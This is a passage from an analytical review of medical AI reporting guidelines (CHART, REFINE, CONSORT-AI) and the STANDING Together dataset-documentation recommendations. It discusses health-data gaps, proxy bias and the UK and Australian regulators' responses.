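CHART doesn't really fill this gap. It covers studies in which researchers put questions to a chatbot and grade the answers, and has 12 items divided into 39 sub-items. Authors have to provide their prompts, query dates and the chatbot's full responses, and report an evaluation of harmful or misleading responses. Huo and colleagues state that CHART does not apply to randomised trials. They plan extensions for other study designs, and in the meantime encourage authors to combine CHART with the guideline for their design, such as CONSORT.

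REFINE comes closer. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) has 44 items, including prompts, temperature and possible overlap between test and training data. It suggests that trials of language models use CONSORT-AI for the trial design and REFINE for the model. The content is useful, but I have doubts about how the panel chose it. All 39 draft items met the threshold for inclusion in the first round of voting, as did all 13 items in the second, so the voting did little to shorten the list. About two-thirds of the group specialised in radiology-related AI, and no outside users tested the checklist before its release.

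The length is a real drawback. Adding REFINE to CONSORT-AI's 51 items brings the total to 95. An author who also followed CHART's interim advice would face 134 entries, many of them overlapping. Journals that struggle to get authors to use one checklist are unlikely to do better with three or four.

Adding a few items on prompts and settings to CONSORT-AI would be a simpler solution for trials. Another reason to revise it is that CONSORT and SPIRIT were both updated in 2025, and their AI extensions were written for the old versions. CHART's developers planned to check for needed changes every six months until the end of 2026, and REFINE's developers plan to re-evaluate their items every two years. In August 2026, Ong and colleagues were still scoring trials against the 14 CONSORT-AI items from 2020.

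## Whether documenting datasets makes medical AI fairer

An AI tested in a well-run, fully reported trial can still work worse for some patients than for others. STANDING Together is based on the argument that gaps in health data cause unequal performance, documentation reveals those gaps, and developers or regulators then act on what they learn. The first two claims hold often enough to make documentation worthwhile. The third depends largely on regulators and funders, who have so far committed to very little.

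### Gaps in the data

A shortage of data sometimes explains unequal performance. Alderman and colleagues cite an algorithm for detecting acute kidney injury that performed worse for women because its training data were unbalanced by sex. Documentation is well suited to this problem because if the curator reports that few of the records come from women, a developer can look for more before building an algorithm.

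Liu's group has looked for such gaps in existing datasets. In 2024 Alderman led a systematic review of public COVID-19 datasets used to develop medical AI. In 2025 Elinor Laws, who also worked on STANDING Together, led similar reviews for mammography and heart failure. *Data Fit for Health Equity* (Laws and Cockburn, 2025) cites all three reviews when it states that health data tend to come from a few high-income countries. Alderman and colleagues add that datasets often record demographic attributes too poorly for anyone to assess who is represented.

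These reviewers have a stake in the answer, since they also wrote the recommendations. But Hau, a medical adviser at Australia's device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), made the same complaint from outside the group. In the talk *AI/ML in Medical Devices Premarket Requirements*, Hau (2024) observed that training and test datasets often had little to do with the population the AI was for, or were too small to be valid.

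Small numbers make test results uncertain, as well as causing problems in training. Suppose an AI is tested on 1,000 patients with a disease, 50 of them from a minority group, and finds 90% of the cases both in that group and among the other 950. The 95% confidence interval is about 88% to 92% for the 950 but about 79% to 96% for the 50, so the AI could be missing a fifth of the cases in the minority group without the developer knowing. STANDING Together rightly tells developers to report this uncertainty, but reducing it would require more patients. Dividing patients by several attributes at once makes each group even smaller.

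The recommendations also tell developers to search for gaps in groups they had not thought of, which carries the opposite risk. Hau warns that exploratory analysis of a dataset can produce chance findings. If a developer compares 20 groups that do not really differ, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% (assuming the comparisons are independent). Alderman and colleagues treat a gap found this way as something that may warrant further investigation, which is about all it can justify.

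More data will not remove every bias. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, tend to read too high in people with darker skin. If a hospital added thousands of these patients to its dataset, it could just collect more wrong readings. The UK government, in its response to an independent review of equity in medical devices, reports the reviewers' advice that bias can enter at any stage of a device's design and use.

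### The algorithm that predicted spending

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues studied a US care-allocation algorithm trained on past spending. It is a difficult case for STANDING Together because a table showing how many Black patients were in the data would not have exposed the algorithm's bias.

Reporting performance by group might not have exposed it either. Suppose two patients are equally ill and should each have $10,000 of care next year. The first will get all of it, but the second, who is Black and has had trouble getting appointments, will get only $6,000 worth. If an algorithm predicts both bills exactly and the hospital offers extra help to everyone with a predicted bill above $8,000, only the first patient will get that help. A developer could publish excellent accuracy figures for both groups and miss the harm, because those figures measure how well the algorithm predicts spending.

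Other recommendations apply more directly. Under item 1.3f, curators should highlight labels at high risk of bias, including proxy variables (measurements that stand in for something else). Under item 2.2c, developers should report any use of relevant attributes as a feature, proxy or label. Item 2.3b, which covers differences between the purposes of the dataset and the AI, would also apply if the spending records came from a billing system. A developer who answered all three honestly would have had to state that the product used spending data to rank patients by need.

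This is an easy test, though, because Alderman and colleagues knew about the case, and the explanations of both 1.3f and 2.2c use health-care cost as an example of a proxy for need. The next bad proxy will probably be one that the explanatory text doesn't mention. The wording covers proxies in general, but it only helps a team that realises it is using one. A company that thinks of its product as a cost predictor might sincerely record spending as a direct measurement.

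Documentation can help investigators find a possible source of error, but they still have to study its effect. Even if the documentation clearly states that health spending is used as a proxy for medical need, the size and direction of the resulting error remain unknown. To find them, investigators need a separate measure of illness, such as diagnoses or test results, and must compare Black and white patients who received the same score from the algorithm.

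Alderman and colleagues are more hopeful because, once researchers had found the bias, developers could reduce it by reformulating the algorithm. This is good evidence that finding a bias can lead to a remedy, but much weaker evidence that documentation helps people find bias, since a research study found it in this case.

### What good documentation can still miss

Documentation can't supply demographic detail that nobody recorded. Laws and Cockburn point out that national datasets may use demographic categories inconsistently and that these categories may describe people's identities only coarsely. If a hospital files patients of Bangladeshi, Chinese and Japanese descent under "Asian", a developer can report good performance for the whole category even if the AI does badly for one of these groups. STANDING Together tells curators to explain how they merged categories and how many entries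 are "unknown" or "other", and to provide the original attributes if possible, which preserves any finer detail the hospital did record.

Protecting patients' privacy can make it harder to test whether a medical AI is fair. In some countries, a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment or execution. Alderman and colleagues therefore tell curators to publish such attributes only as totals if individual records would put people in danger. But a developer who knows that 3% of the patients in a dataset belong to a persecuted group, but not which 3%, can't calculate how well the AI works for them. That is the most important test for fairness, and the dataset can't support it even when its documentation is as good as it can safely be. The developer could run the test on other data, collected with consent and kept under tighter control, but that costs money.

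When a dataset omits an attribute such as race, developers lack that information, but algorithms can still infer race from other health data without being trained to do so. The algorithms may then use it as a shortcut in their predictions.

Item 2.1a calls for documentation of every dataset used over the life of an AI health technology, but a company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's general-purpose language model usually can't see the training data. It can comply by stating that the documentation is unavailable and explaining why. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not write the recommendations specifically for such models, though they think most of them still apply. In Australia, Chambers' *Ensuring healthy levels of AI regulation* told device makers to expect standards for using and validating datasets of unknown provenance.

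For these products, the recommendations on testing are more useful than those on documentation, because a developer can check how a chatbot answers patients of different ages or in different languages without knowing what data the model was trained on. The test data still need good documentation, or nobody will know which groups the results cover.

### Fairness without a pass mark

In a 2021 article, *Equity in essence*, Judy Gichoya, a radiology researcher at Emory University, and her colleagues called for the field to make fairness operational, meaning something developers can carry out and others can check. CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI do badly by that standard, since neither requires investigators to compare the AI's errors across groups of patients. STANDING Together does better, since its recommendations include naming groups in advance, measuring performance in each and writing a plan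 to reduce the risks, all of which a team can do and an outsider can check.

STANDING Together does not limit how much an AI's performance may differ between groups. A developer could satisfy the recommendations by reporting that an AI finds 92% of cancers in one group and 80% in another, discussing the clinical implications, and promising to monitor the gap. During the project, regulators and others told the team that they struggled to know what standard to set for acceptable practice. The final text gives them a much better description of what to examine but does not set that standard.

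Alderman and colleagues defend both this and the lack of a fixed list of groups by arguing that what matters varies between countries and uses. (They stay neutral on statistical methods for evening out performance for a different reason, because researchers have not settled which methods are valid.) The defence is a fair argument against a single worldwide limit, since a 12-point gap would mean something quite different in an app that grades acne than in one that looks for cancer. But the decision then passes to whoever approves or buys each product, and a principle gives that person little basis for challenging a company that insists its gap is acceptable. Gichoya later co-authored STANDING Together, so she is not an opponent of the project.

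Laws and Cockburn want more organisations to adopt the recommendations, but note a lack of supporting tools, such as documentation standards and operating guidance. Alderman and colleagues chose not to prescribe a format, and point readers to two existing templates, Datasheets for Datasets and Healthsheet. Each team therefore has to work out how to fit the 29 recommendations into a template written for another purpose.

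Laws and Cockburn give a useful sketch of how a health system could apply the recommendations while building an AI to detect deterioration in pregnant women. But they cite no case in which a team applied the recommendations and found a bias it would otherwise have missed, and they ask users to publish their experiences. Until independent teams do so, the case for the recommendations rests mostly on reasoning and on examples of bias found by other means.

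The cost of documenting datasets can work against the aim of making medical AI fairer. Laws and Cockburn warn that full implementation "may come at significant resource costs" to health systems already short of money, and Alderman and colleagues accept that small teams and individual researchers may find it particularly hard. A district hospital in a poor country may not be able to pay someone to trace where every record came from, as a rich university hospital can, and its patients are among those most often missing from health data. If journals or regulators came to prefer well-documented datasets, developers might drop the district hospital's data and make their training sets less diverse.

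Alderman and colleagues rely partly on their rule that a team should openly explain any recommendation it cannot meet. Following the rule takes few resources, but its success depends on developers viewing a dataset with openly reported gaps more favourably than a neat one with no reported gaps. They also want funders to pay for the work, which would have more effect if funders agreed.

### Regulators and funders

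The STANDING Together recommendations are not binding in themselves, and their statement of scope lets regulators and funders decide whether to make them compulsory. Laws and Cockburn write that the MHRA, the TGA and the UK's Medical Research Council (MRC) have "acknowledged" the recommendations, which implies neither endorsement nor a mandate.

The MHRA's roadmap for its programme on software and AI as medical devices includes the STANDING Together project as a tool to identify bias. Its inclusion doesn't oblige manufacturers to use it. Nor is it an independent assessment of the recommendations, since two of their authors work for the MHRA and a third did while contributing.

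Australia's regulator, the TGA, requires manufacturers to hold evidence including a description of the populations in their training and test data, for example by age, gender and ethnicity. They must also justify the size of their datasets statistically and explain why the data suit the Australians on whom the AI will be used. The TGA adds that "independent global draft consensus standards could provide a basis" for structuring this information.

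That phrase probably refers to STANDING Together, although the TGA does not name it there. The description fits, and Laws and Cockburn cite the TGA's guidance on AI and medical device software as acknowledging the recommendations. The word "draft" is out of date, since the team finished them in 2023. Either way, manufacturers must describe the populations, but the suggestion about how to do it is optional, so a manufacturer who has never heard of STANDING Together can comply. In the talk, Hau instead pointed manufacturers to an international technical report on bias in AI and to position statements from Australian colleges of radiologists and dermatologists.

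Laws and Cockburn cite the MRC's 2024 policy page on embedding diversity in research design. A public funder is well placed to help because it can pay for documentation at the start of a project, when the missing details are cheapest to collect. But acknowledgement in a policy does not make documentation a condition of a grant, and Laws and Cockburn themselves say that adoption and implementation still need work.

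Stronger rules may be coming in the UK. In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body with no legal powers, chaired by Denniston. The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026 (National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, 2026). They treat health equity as a critical aspect of a device's safety and performance, according to HTN's trade-press summary, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

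Denniston's role as chair doesn't show that the Commission used the guidelines. Neither HTN's summary nor the MHRA's short public summaries mention CONSORT-AI, SPIRIT-AI or STANDING Together, but summaries leave out most citations, so the Commission may still have drawn on them. Concern about biased devices in the UK also has other sources, including the *Independent Review of Equity in Medical Devices*, which warned that AI could harm women, ethnic minorities and disadvantaged groups.

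According to HTN, the Commission said that many AI products are on the market as Class I devices, the lowest-risk category, on the manufacturer's own declaration, and that some may need more oversight than self-registration before use. Documentation does little to protect patients if no regulator reads it before the product reaches them. The Commission also proposed fines for manufacturers who fail to meet legal requirements. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. Fines could make manufacturers take unequal performance much more seriously, provided the new rules require them to measure it.
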